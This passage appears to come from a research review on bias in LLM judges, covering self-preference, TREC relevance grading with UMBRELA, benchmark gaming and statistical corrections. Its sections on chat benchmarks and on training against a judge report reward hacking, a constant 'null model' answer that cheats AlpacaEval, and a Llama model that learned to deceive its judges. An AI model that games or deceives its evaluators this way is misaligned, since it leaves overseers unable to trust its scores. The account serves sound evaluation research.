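Removing GPT-4o and its whole family from a ranking that GPT-4o judges still leaves in a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers. The regression with terms for self-preference and family preference would treat this model as unrelated to the judge, so neither term would capture its advantage. The model's developer could gain this advantage without optimising for the judge or even knowing which judge the benchmark would use.

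A builder can't exclude all such students either, because most developers don't disclose what they trained on. The problem is easier for a team that trained the candidates itself. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which evaluates an AI coach for dental hygiene, checks whether a Claude judge favours models trained on Claude's text. It compares Claude's scores with those of a control judge and reports a bias only if the difference is statistically clear.

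Excluding the judge's own answers also leaves in candidate models that share its mistakes. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often 18 models from six families failed the same biology and psychology questions than the questions' difficulty would explain. Three of the models then judged answers about law and business. A judge's approval was less reliable for candidates that shared more mistakes with it, with a rank correlation of 0.51.

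Part of this correlation may reflect the candidate's ability, because any judge's approval is less reliable when the candidate is usually wrong. But Goel and colleagues found a similar link with accuracy held constant. Kuai and colleagues also found overlapping mistakes among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from different developers, but could not determine whether the cause was shared training data, training on one another's output or something else.

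## What happens when systems are optimised for a model's ratings?

A system can benefit from a judge's bias by accident, as a student model does when the judge is related to its teacher. Developers can also optimise for the judge's ratings deliberately, by building the judge into their system, adjusting answers to suit its known biases, or training a model on its ratings. Scores may then rise faster than quality, and quality sometimes falls. The clearest measurements come from search engines, because people and a model graded the same results.

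### The case for letting a model grade search results

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises a yearly evaluation of search systems called the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). For a 2024 task, 19 teams submitted 77 runs. Each run was one system's output, a ranked list of passages for each of 301 queries. The passages came from a collection of about 113 million, and the queries came from the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing, misspellings included.

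NIST's assessors normally read the passages that the runs ranked near the top. They grade each one from 0, for a passage unrelated to the query, to 3, for one that is devoted to the query and contains an answer. In 2024 GPT-4o graded passages too, through a tool called UMBRELA. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and Thakur, 2024) describes the tool as an open-source reproduction of a method from Bing. It prompts GPT-4o to grade a passage, given the query and the definitions of the four grades. GPT-4o graded passages for all 301 queries, while the assessors graded passages for 27 queries in the usual way.

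A standard formula, NDCG, turns the grades into a score for each ranked list. Relevant passages count for more near the top:

DCG = sum of [grade at position *i* / log₂(*i* + 1)]

NDCG = DCG / highest possible DCG for that query

Suppose a query has only three passages, with grades 3, 2 and 0. Listing them in that order gives the highest possible DCG, 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 0/2 = 4.26. A system that swaps the last two gets 3/1 + 0/1.58 + 2/2 = 4, so its NDCG is 4/4.26, or 0.94. Listing them in reverse order gives an NDCG of 0.65. A run's score is its average NDCG over all queries.

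Researchers then compare the ranking of systems that people's grades produce with the ranking that the model's grades produce. Kendall's tau does this by counting pairs of systems:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) compared a ranking of systems based on UMBRELA's assessments with one based on human assessments. When they calculated NDCG on the top 20 passages, the tau between the two rankings was 0.89, which means the rankings disagreed on about one pair of systems in 18. With the top 100 passages, tau was 0.94. With random sets of nine queries instead of 27, it still averaged 0.77 for the top 20. They concluded that UMBRELA can replace human assessors for ranking systems.

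Upadhyay and colleagues also tried two ways of combining human and UMBRELA grading. For some queries, assessors read only the passages that UMBRELA had not graded 0. For others, they also saw UMBRELA's grades and could correct them. Neither method seemed to bring the ranking closer to the fully human one, so the researchers saw no clear benefit in the extra human work. This comparison is rough because each method covered different queries.

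UMBRELA was more lenient than the human assessors, but this wouldn't change the ranking if it were equally lenient toward every system. The assessors also seem to make mistakes. For a query about high cancer rates on the east coast, one assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European heritage, which UMBRELA graded 0.

Agreement was much weaker on individual queries, where tau averaged 0.55. It rose to 0.72 when assessors had seen UMBRELA's grades. This looks like the anchoring that other experiments found, although the queries were also different, which may explain some of the rise.

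Later work also found that a model can rank systems well without grading passages as people do. In *Judging the Judges*, Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) collected 42 sets of model-made grades from eight teams. Many of the sets ranked the systems in much the same order but differed in how high they scored them. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes a grading task in which even the best automatic graders reached an agreement of only 0.30–0.34 with people.

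Whether a model's grades are good enough to compare search systems also depends on the score used. *NormasTCU* (2026), a search benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, found them good enough for scores that depend on the order of results, including NDCG, but inadequate for scores that only count the relevant documents in the first ten results.

Rankings can stay accurate despite many wrong grades because errors average out over queries and systems. This only works if the errors don't favour particular systems, which is hard to guarantee once a system includes the model that grades it.

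### When the judge is part of the search engine

Grading a passage and ranking it are nearly the same task, since both require predicting how relevant the passage is. A team can therefore have a model grade its results and then move the highest-graded ones to the top. This is called re-ranking, and TREC allows it.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, dispute the conclusion that LLM judgments can replace human ones. They point out that including weak systems raises tau because any judge can tell them from strong ones. Among the 20 best systems, tau was only 0.51, so people and UMBRELA disagreed on the order of about one pair in four. The system UMBRELA ranked first was fifth in the human ranking. Researchers need accuracy at the top of the ranking to show that a new method beats the best existing ones.

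Clarke's team had also entered two runs that used a model's judgments. They designed one of them to exploit the automatic grading. They pooled the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had it compare the best in pairs. The run ranked fifth under UMBRELA's grades and 28th under human grades, even though the team used a different prompt from UMBRELA's.

The other run was the organisers' baseline run, re-ranked with a model. Re-ranking moved it from ninth to fourth by people's grades and from seventh to third by UMBRELA's, so using a model's judgments produced a real improvement in this case. UMBRELA ranked the two runs fifth and third, while people ranked them 24 places apart.

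Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team used the judge. They re-ranked every run with UMBRELA's own grades and scored the results twice, once with the same grades and once with people's grades. The table shows tau between the two resulting rankings of the runs.

| Systems compared | Original runs | Re-ranked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
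| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five re-ranked systems, UMBRELA's grades and people's grades put seven of the ten pairs in opposite orders (tau = −0.40). Twelve systems had an NDCG above 0.95 by UMBRELA's grades, but only 0.68–0.72 by people's.

The re-ranking also consistently improved the search results as graded by people, so optimising for the judge helped users even though it made the judge less useful for measuring performance.

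In the worked example with systems A and B, the ranking stayed correct if every developer copied the judge's style to the same degree. Copying by everyone does more damage here because it removes a difference that the score should measure. Once every system sorts its passages by UMBRELA's grades, those grades can't show which system sorts well, only which one found more passages that UMBRELA grades highly.

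Part of the fall in tau probably occurred because re-ranking made the systems more alike, and any two judges would agree less about similar systems. Clarke and Dietz did not report re-ranking with an unrelated model, which would have shown how large this effect was. Among the best 15 or 20 systems, agreement was already poor and fell only slightly. People had graded just 27 queries, and the result for the top five systems depends on ten pairs with similar scores, so a few different queries could change that result. The simulation is also an extreme case because every system had the judge's exact grades, though a team could come close to this by running the public tool itself.

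Not all of the gap between 0.95 and 0.70 is inflation, because a list sorted perfectly by one person's grades would also lose points under another person's. The more serious problem is that systems near the maximum have almost no room to improve their scores. A new system that judged relevance more accurately than UMBRELA would lose points wherever its judgments differed from UMBRELA's.

In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) repeat the demonstration and take a position between the two sides. One of them, Nick Craswell of Microsoft, also co-wrote the original case for UMBRELA. The group accepts that UMBRELA is a valid judge of systems that don't use a tool like it, and encourages developers to use it for re-ranking. But the group expects more systems to re-rank this way, which would leave fewer that UMBRELA can judge fairly.

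### Does a judge prefer results that a model ranked?

A system may not need the judge's own grades to benefit. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) tested this with queries from TREC's 2019 and 2020 competitions. BM25, an older keyword-matching method, found 100 passages for each query, and several language models re-ranked them. For comparison, the researchers also sorted the passages by people's grades, which gives the best possible order by that measure, and made worse versions of it by swapping good passages with bad ones.

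These are some of the NDCG scores for 2019:

| Who or what ordered the passages | Scored with people's grades | Scored with Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades |
|---|---|---|
| People's grades | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| People's grades, with the top and bottom passages swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| RankT5, an older model | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |

For both 2019 and 2020, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored every model-made ranking above the one based on people's grades. When it compared only rankings based on people's grades, it put them in roughly the right order, with a tau of 0.60 for 2019 and 0.87 for 2020. Including the other systems lowered tau to 0.08 for 2019 and 0.14 for 2020.

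Balog and colleagues call this a clear bias toward rankings made by models. A list sorted by people's grades will always score best on those same grades, so the experiment can't show whether people or the models judged relevance better. It does show that the models agree with one another in ways that people's grades don't reflect. All of these models came from Google, so some of that agreement may be a preference for models from the same family.

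The researchers found no such bias toward text written by AI. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded both versions. The rewritten passages received slightly more low grades than the originals. When the researchers put rewritten passages into the lists sorted by people's grades, the scores hardly changed, going from 0.883 to 0.868 for 2019 and from 0.818 to 0.825 for 2020. They tested only one rewriter and one judge, but the result makes sense because deciding whether a passage answers a query leaves less room for style to matter than deciding which of two essays is better.

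In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) had eight re-ranking models each judge the rankings produced by all eight and by BM25. Each model tended to score its own ranking highest, followed by those of models from its own family. For example, two RankLLaMA models of different sizes each placed itself first and the other second.

The same models judged older TREC submissions reasonably well, ranking the systems at least as accurately as UMBRELA in roughly half of the comparisons. A judge's high correlation with human judgements on existing systems is therefore poor evidence that the judge will fairly rate a system that contains it.

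The same study found a weakness in human grading. Rank1, a family of models that reason before they rank, scored low on human grades, probably because assessors had never seen many of the passages it found. Passages without a grade earn no credit, and assessors had graded 76–85% of the top ten results from the smallest Rank1 model, compared with over 95% for the smaller RankLLaMA model. A model has an advantage over a fixed set of human grades because it can grade new passages as systems find them.

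### How developers can raise a chat score

Chat benchmarks give developers a similar opportunity. AlpacaEval, like Arena-Hard-Auto, has a judge model compare each candidate's answer with a fixed baseline answer. The requests and baseline answers are public, so developers know which answers a candidate has to beat, and they also know which model will judge it.

One way to raise a model's ratings is to copy a stronger model. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined models such as Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala, which were trained to imitate proprietary systems like ChatGPT. According to *Securing Large Language Models* (2024), the study found that imitation improved open models, but they still lagged behind the proprietary systems in factuality and problem solving. If imitation transfers a model's style more easily than its knowledge, a judge that favours that style will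 overrate the imitators. The experiments on preference leakage found that some judges do favour such models.

Another way is to write longer answers. AlpacaEval's judge liked them, so a developer could raise a model's win rate by making it wordier. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction, which *RainbowPO* (2024) explains. A regression predicts the judge's choice from the model, the request and the difference in length between the two answers. In simplified form:

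P(judge prefers the candidate) = *σ*(*m* + *r* + *l*)

The term *m* stands for the model, *r* for the request and *l* for the effect of the length difference. The corrected win rate is the average prediction with *l* set to zero, as if both answers were equally long. Suppose *m* is 0.2, *r* is 0 and *l* is 0.65 because the candidate's answer is longer. The judge prefers the candidate 70% of the time, but the candidate's corrected win rate is 55%.

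The length correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98, which suggests that the judge had favoured long answers more than the voters did. But a long answer sometimes wins because it contains more useful information, and the regression can't easily separate that from padding. It also doesn't correct for any other feature of style.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant answer to every request. The null model had a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. This was a deliberate attack and isn't evidence that developers cheat in this way, but it proves that a model could get a high score from these judges without giving useful or relevant answers.

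Version 2 of Arena-Hard changed the judge to GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5. The two baselines are now o3-mini and, for creative writing, Gemini 2.0 Flash. When Gemini judges creative writing, the judge and the baseline therefore belong to the same family, as they did in the original version. Undeserved high ratings may be harder to get from newer judges than from the original GPT-4, but an experiment with trained models found that it is still possible.

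### Training a model on a judge's ratings

The attacks so far required people to find a weakness, but reinforcement learning can find one automatically. A model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the judge has a flaw that raises scores, training will tend to reward answers that exploit it, even if nobody knows the flaw exists. This is called reward hacking.

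*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into true quality, bias and noise, and defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias while true quality stays the same or falls. Nobody can observe true quality directly, so researchers usually score the answers with a second, stronger judge that isn't used in training.

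*Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains how to use this second judge to tell reward hacking from a bias that was there from the start. If the training judge always adds 5 points, its scores will stay 5 points above the second judge's, and both will rise or fall together. If the training judge's scores rise while the second judge's fall, a constant bias can't be the cause. The model's answers have changed in a way that only the training judge rewards. In the formula from the worked example, *b* stays the same and similarity grows.

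In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate the scores, from 0 to 9, given by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They then used these smaller judges to train three other models, and scored the results with gpt-oss-120b as a second judge. When the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first, most of the trained models eventually received the maximum of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and later fell. Using larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

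A Llama 3.1 8B model trained with judges that reasoned before scoring learned to deceive them instead of doing what users asked, as the researchers found by reading 100 of its answers. These judges had seemed to solve the problem because the scores gpt-oss-120b gave kept rising too. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the deception did not stop it.

The deception also worked on Arena-Hard version 2, where the judge was GPT-4.1, which the model had never trained against. The table includes a second version of the model, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs.

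| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

A small model from 2024 thus came close to o3 on both parts of the benchmark without becoming nearly as capable. The other two models the researchers trained with the scoring judges did not do as well on Arena-Hard, so training against a judge doesn't always produce an attack that transfers. But when it does, checking the results with a second judge is falsely reassuring. In this case, the researchers discovered the problem only by reading the answers.

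A judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted the results of training with it. A 14B judge that didn't reason agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than a 4B judge that did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 against 0.86). Yet training with the 14B judge led to falling scores from gpt-oss-120b, while training with the 4B judge led to answers that fooled gpt-oss-120b. Researchers measure a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers, but training pushes a model towards unusual ones that the judge gets wrong.

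### Training on a rubric

Splitting a judgment into separate criteria might leave less to exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using a rubric for each question. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for one version and the more accurate GPT-oss-120B for another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results.

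At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met:

exploitation rate = newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / all newly credited criteria

Each criterion was weighted by its importance in the rubric. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate for medical questions rose from 39% at the first measurement to 65% at the end. The initial 39% mostly reflects mistakes the judge made anyway, while the 26-point increase came with further training. For science questions, the rate rose from 63% to 75%. With GPT-oss-120B as the judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

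The judge made nearly the same types of mistake throughout training. It gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for points the answer only implied, or for being on roughly the right topic. Training produced more answers that benefited from these mistakes. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen come from different developers, so this damage doesn't depend on a judge favouring models from its own family.

The judges differed in the same way in a test on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-oss-120B was still improving at the end.

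Even with the better judge, the trained model's advantage depended on the rubrics. The panel preferred its medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubrics, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when comparing answers without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

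This probably happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. Criteria that did this carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalised errors or other faults carried 8.6%. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could be wrong or rambling. The trained model wrote longer answers with more factual claims, and more of those claims were false. These results fit the explanation, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it by changing the weights.

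Both training experiments relied on models to score the results. Mahmoud and colleagues checked that their panel's marks agreed with experts' about as well as experts agree with one another, but no physician compared the trained model with the original. Without a rubric, the panel may have preferred answers just because they were shorter. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each training setup only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

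Judges are especially easy to exploit when they have no reference answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that such a judge wrongly accepted 71.9% of incorrect answers in one test, but only 1.2% when it first had to commit to its own answer. The judge could evidently have rejected most of those answers, but what it read persuaded it to accept them. This safeguard depends on the judge being able to answer the question correctly, so it helps less with design problems or essays that have many good answers.

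## How can a benchmark builder test for the bias and reduce it?

A builder who suspects that references favour the model that wrote them can have a second model write another set and score the same answers again. Suppose that models X and Y both answer a benchmark's questions and each also writes a full set of references. These scores are invented:

| Candidate | References by X | References by Y |
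|---|---|---|
| X | 82 | 76 |
| Y | 75 | 79 |
| X's lead | +7 | −3 |

Each model wins on its own references. Let *d* be X's real lead and *h* the home advantage, meaning the points a model gains when it wrote the references. X's lead is then *d* + *h* on its own references and *d* − *h* on Y's, so

*d* = (7 − 3) / 2 = 2

*h* = (7 + 3) / 2 = 5.

X is better by 2 points, but a builder who used only Y's references would have ranked Y first. It doesn't matter if one set of references is stricter than the other, as long as it lowers both models' scores by the same number of points.

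The calculation assumes that the two reference sets are equally good, since errors in one set could shrink or reverse the real lead there. It also assumes that both models have the same home advantage. If X gains 8 points from its own references and Y gains only 2 from its own, the same four scores would mean that Y is better by 1 point. The average home advantage is 5 points in both cases, so the test is better at detecting bias than at deciding which model is better. Human-written references for some of the questions could help show which one is.

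The same test works for judges. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that discuss images, eleven models each graded the conversations of all eleven. The researchers then removed differences in quality and leniency from each score:

self-preference = score a model gives itself − its average score from all judges − its average score as a judge + overall average

All eleven results were positive, and they averaged 2.6 points out of 100. The largest was 12.9 points, for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest model in the study. Some of that may come from poor judgment, as with Gemma 3 4B's high scores for itself. Like other comparisons between judges, the grid can't reveal a preference that all eleven share.

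Editing answers tests a judge more directly. A judge should keep its verdict when only the style changes, and change it when a small edit makes the answer wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tried both kinds of edit on scientific claims and asked seven judges whether each claim went beyond its evidence. People determined which edits changed the correct verdict, and three separate model families wrote the edits, checked them and judged the results. When set to be about equally stable, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it, a weakness that a test for style bias alone would have missed.

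### Changing the references

The most obvious remedy is to have experts write the references. *Response drift across frontier large language models*, from July 2026, describes how experts with at least five years' experience and no ties to the developers drafted an answer to each of 62 questions. At least two other experts reviewed each draft for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the group revised it until everyone agreed. The references were to be 150 to 400 words long, in plain expository prose.

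This removes the model's choices as well as its phrasing, but it needs at least three experts per question. Nobody has measured how much bias it removes, because the study had no model-written references for comparison. Like the ERI builders, its researchers argue that any remaining style bias affects all the models equally, which isn't necessarily true. They note that the gap between the two best models and the other eight varied from 0 to 73 percentage points across questions, even though the references had the same style. That rules out a constant style bias, but not one that depends on the question.

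They concede that a correct answer with a different structure or emphasis could lose marks, and they recommend using several references per question. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) shows why. It compares models' solutions with prize-winning papers from a modelling contest, using between 1 and 18 papers per task. In a task on whether momentum exists in tennis, ten of the 11 winning papers concluded that it does, but the paper that had served as the only reference concluded that it doesn't. A model that agrees with the ten now scores 0.909, and one that agrees with the old reference scores 0.091. Using all 11 papers is fairer than relying on one, but it still penalises a defensible minority view. The builders say that the score on this task reflects which valid statistical test a model chose, not how well it models.

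References from several models are cheaper. They reduce each model's influence, much as merging tests from several models did in *SILENCER*, but they can put models that wrote no references at a disadvantage. If the builder averages the scores from X's and Y's references, X and Y each keep half of their home advantage, or 2.5 points, while a third model that wrote no references gets no advantage.

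The builder can avoid this by leaving out a model's own references when scoring it, as *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (2026) does when it scores open-ended answers in Khmer without a judge. Putting the models' own references back raised the scores of the models that wrote them by up to 0.04. It also changed eight places in a ranking of 19 models, mostly because models that had written references moved above models that had written none.

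Leaving out a model's own references may not be enough. The Khmer builders also replaced one model family's references with those of an outside family. Models from the first family then did worse relative to the others, even if they hadn't written any references themselves. The effect was strongest for GPT, Gemini and Claude. Leaving out the whole family's references would therefore be safer.

This also has a drawback, because candidates are then scored against different references. In the invented example, X would score 76 on Y's references and Y would score 75 on X's. X's lead is 1 point instead of 2 because X's references produce slightly higher scores. With many references per question, such differences should mostly average out.

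### Choosing an outside judge

A judge from a family with no candidates in the ranking can't favour itself or its relatives. This has little downside if a good outside judge exists, but the strongest judges are often the models a benchmark builder most needs to rank. An outside judge can still favour models trained on its text or accept mistakes it shares with a candidate.

All candidates should be scored by the same judge or judges, unless the builder corrects for differences in leniency. Giving each candidate a different outside judge can do more harm than the bias it removes. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, the judges' average scores ranged from 40 to 72 out of 100, a difference more than ten times as large as the average self-preference.

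### Panels of judges

A panel reduces the influence of any one judge. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) combined three small models from different developers: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The table shows how well the panel, its best member and GPT-4 agreed with people (Cohen's kappa) on three sets of factual questions. All the judges had human-written reference answers.

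| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4. On chat prompts from Arena-Hard, its ranking was also closer to the Chatbot Arena voters' ranking, with a Kendall correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while the voters ranked it fourth.

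The panel's errors also varied less from candidate to candidate, which matters more for a ranking. On HotpotQA, the gap between the panel's score and people's score had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across the candidates, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

Some of the panel's advantage over GPT-4 came from the prompt GPT-4 was given. On Natural Questions, telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel scored only slightly higher than Haiku on two of the sets and lower on the third.

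Later tests were less favourable. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of *r*, they provide about as much information as this number of independent judges:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

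On the main data set, *r* was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, against roughly 94% for a simulated panel whose judges had the same error rates but made independent errors. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels.

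The best single judge was about as good as the panel on this data set and better on the other two (84.2% against 77.7%, and 91.2% against 88.7%). But the best judge varied by data set, and a builder needs human labels to identify it. The items also came from a collection built to study disagreement between people, so some of the judges' "errors" were probably reasonable minority views.

Using the same model several times adds even less. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels online shopping data, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so the 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still outperformed each of its members.

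The choice of members may matter more than their number. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth about two votes by a similar measure. They then replaced up to two members of panels made up of the five or seven most accurate judges. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy and the replacements between 15th and 32nd, but the panels became 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The strong models had been making the same mistakes, so combining them helped little. The gains are small, though, and finding the right swap also requires human labels.

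Averaging scores across a panel of judges reduces self-preference but not the errors that all the judges share. Suppose each judge gives its own answers 5 extra points, and every judge gives 3 extra points to a polished style that people don't value. A polished answer gets 8 undeserved points when its writer is the only judge. With five judges including the writer, it gets 3 + 5/5 = 4, and with a hundred, slightly more than 3. Models from different developers can share such a style bias because they learned from similar text, from one another's output or from similar human ratings.

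*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found a shared bias of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored the diagnoses of ten models. The three judges agreed closely with one another but were consistently stricter than panels of medical experts. The researchers could detect this bias only because they had 300 expert scores, which they then used to calibrate the judges.

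### Changing the answers

If a judge favours a familiar style, the builder can have another model rewrite all the answers before judging. The rewriting is meant to remove all differences in style, while AlpacaEval's length correction uses statistics to adjust only for length.

Rewriting roughly halved the preference that one pair of judges showed for their own students, but reduced another pair's by less than a quarter. Mahbub and Feng reduced self-preference by substituting synonyms, but making the answers' styles more alike brought it back, apparently because judges then favoured the answer they agreed with.

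Rewriting also adds a model call for every answer, and the rewriting model's own habits could favour some candidates. It may correct a mistake or introduce one, so people should compare a sample of answers before and after rewriting. Rewriting is unsuitable for a benchmark of writing quality, which should measure style. For factual or technical answers, a builder could score both the original and rewritten answers and treat a large change in the ranking as a warning.

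### Changing the judge

Asking a judge to choose the better answer on each of several criteria may help if the judge is badly biased. A more radical option is to change the judge's internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests this on Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three other models provided the gold standard.

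In one version, the researchers took the judge's average activations when it chose fairly, subtracted its average activations when it wrongly chose its own summary, and added the difference to its activations during judging. This is called activation steering. In another version, they used optimisation to find the numbers to add. They also tried fine-tuning the judge. The table gives the share of verdicts that each method reversed. The steering figures come from tests in which the judge wasn't told who had written each summary.

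| Method | Wrongly chose its own | Rightly chose its own | Rightly chose the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by averages | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering by optimisation | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Despite the 97% figure, steering by averages mostly pushed the judge toward the rival's summary, whether or not it was better. Judge X, the hypothetical judge that compared 100 pairs, rightly chose its own answer 63 times, wrongly chose it 7 times and rightly chose the rival's 21 times. At the rates in the table, this kind of steering would correct about 7 of its verdicts and spoil about 60. Fine-tuning would correct 3 or 4 and spoil 8 or 9.

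Steering adds little computation, but it requires access to the judge's internals, which rules out most leading commercial models. The evidence comes from one small judge and one task. For now, steering is better suited to research on self-preference than to scoring a benchmark.

### Correcting scores with a sample of human verdicts

A builder can also accept that the judge is biased, measure the bias on a random sample of answers that people have judged, and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this method for scientific data in general. For an average score, the formula is

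corrected score = judge's average on the large set − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict) on the sample

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a candidate's answers to 5,000 questions. People and the judge then both grade the candidate's answers to another 100 questions, drawn at random from the same source. The judge passes 82 and people pass 74, so the judge's pass rate is 8 points too high and the corrected score is 80 − 8 = 72%.

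The correction works whatever the cause of the judge's bias, including self-preference, family preference and a taste that all models share, as long as people's marks are the right standard. But the answers people mark must be a random sample. If they mark only the answers on which judges disagree, the measured bias won't apply to the rest.

The corrected score is also uncertain, because 100 answers give only a rough estimate of the bias. Its standard error is

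√(variance of the judge–human difference / *n* + variance of the judge's verdicts / *N*)

where *n* is the size of the human sample and *N* the size of the large set. Suppose the 8-point difference arises because the judge passes 11 answers that people fail and fails 3 that people pass. The 95% interval is then 72% ± 7 points. The human verdicts alone would give 74% ± 9 points, so 5,000 model verdicts have narrowed the interval only slightly.

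With a poor judge, the correction can even make the interval wider than the human verdicts alone would. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight, chosen from the data. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. With the best weight, the precision depends on the correlation *ρ* between the judge's verdicts and people's:

effective sample = *n* / (1 − *ρ*² × (1 − *n*/*N*))

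In the example, *ρ*² is about 0.375, so the 100 human verdicts give as much precision as about 158 would. To narrow the interval to ±2 points, the builder would still need roughly 1,300 human verdicts for each candidate.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, *ρ*² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge is no more accurate at judging than the candidate is at the task. The judge then at most doubles the effective size of the human sample, however many answers it marks. In their experiments the gain was usually smaller, and it exceeded a factor of two mainly when leading models judged a much weaker one. This limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering, as it may be when the judge has a good reference.

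The correction is necessary even when a judge's agreement with people is high. Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge that agrees with people on 85% of answers could still score one candidate 15 points too high and another 15 points too low. That is the worst case, but it means the builder has to measure the bias separately for each candidate.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested what happens when researchers skip the correction. In simulations with rating scales, false findings of a difference were most common when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because when a judge has little random error, even a small consistent bias looks statistically significant.

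Arawjo recommends at least 30 human verdicts for each system in a comparison, and advises against any correction with fewer than 15. When systems answer the same questions, people should mark every system's answers to the sampled questions. The judge is worth using if *ρ*² is 0.4 or more, but if it is below 0.2, the builder may as well use the human verdicts alone. The builder must also adjust the judge's prompt on separate data, because a judge tuned on the human sample will look more accurate on that sample than it is on other data.

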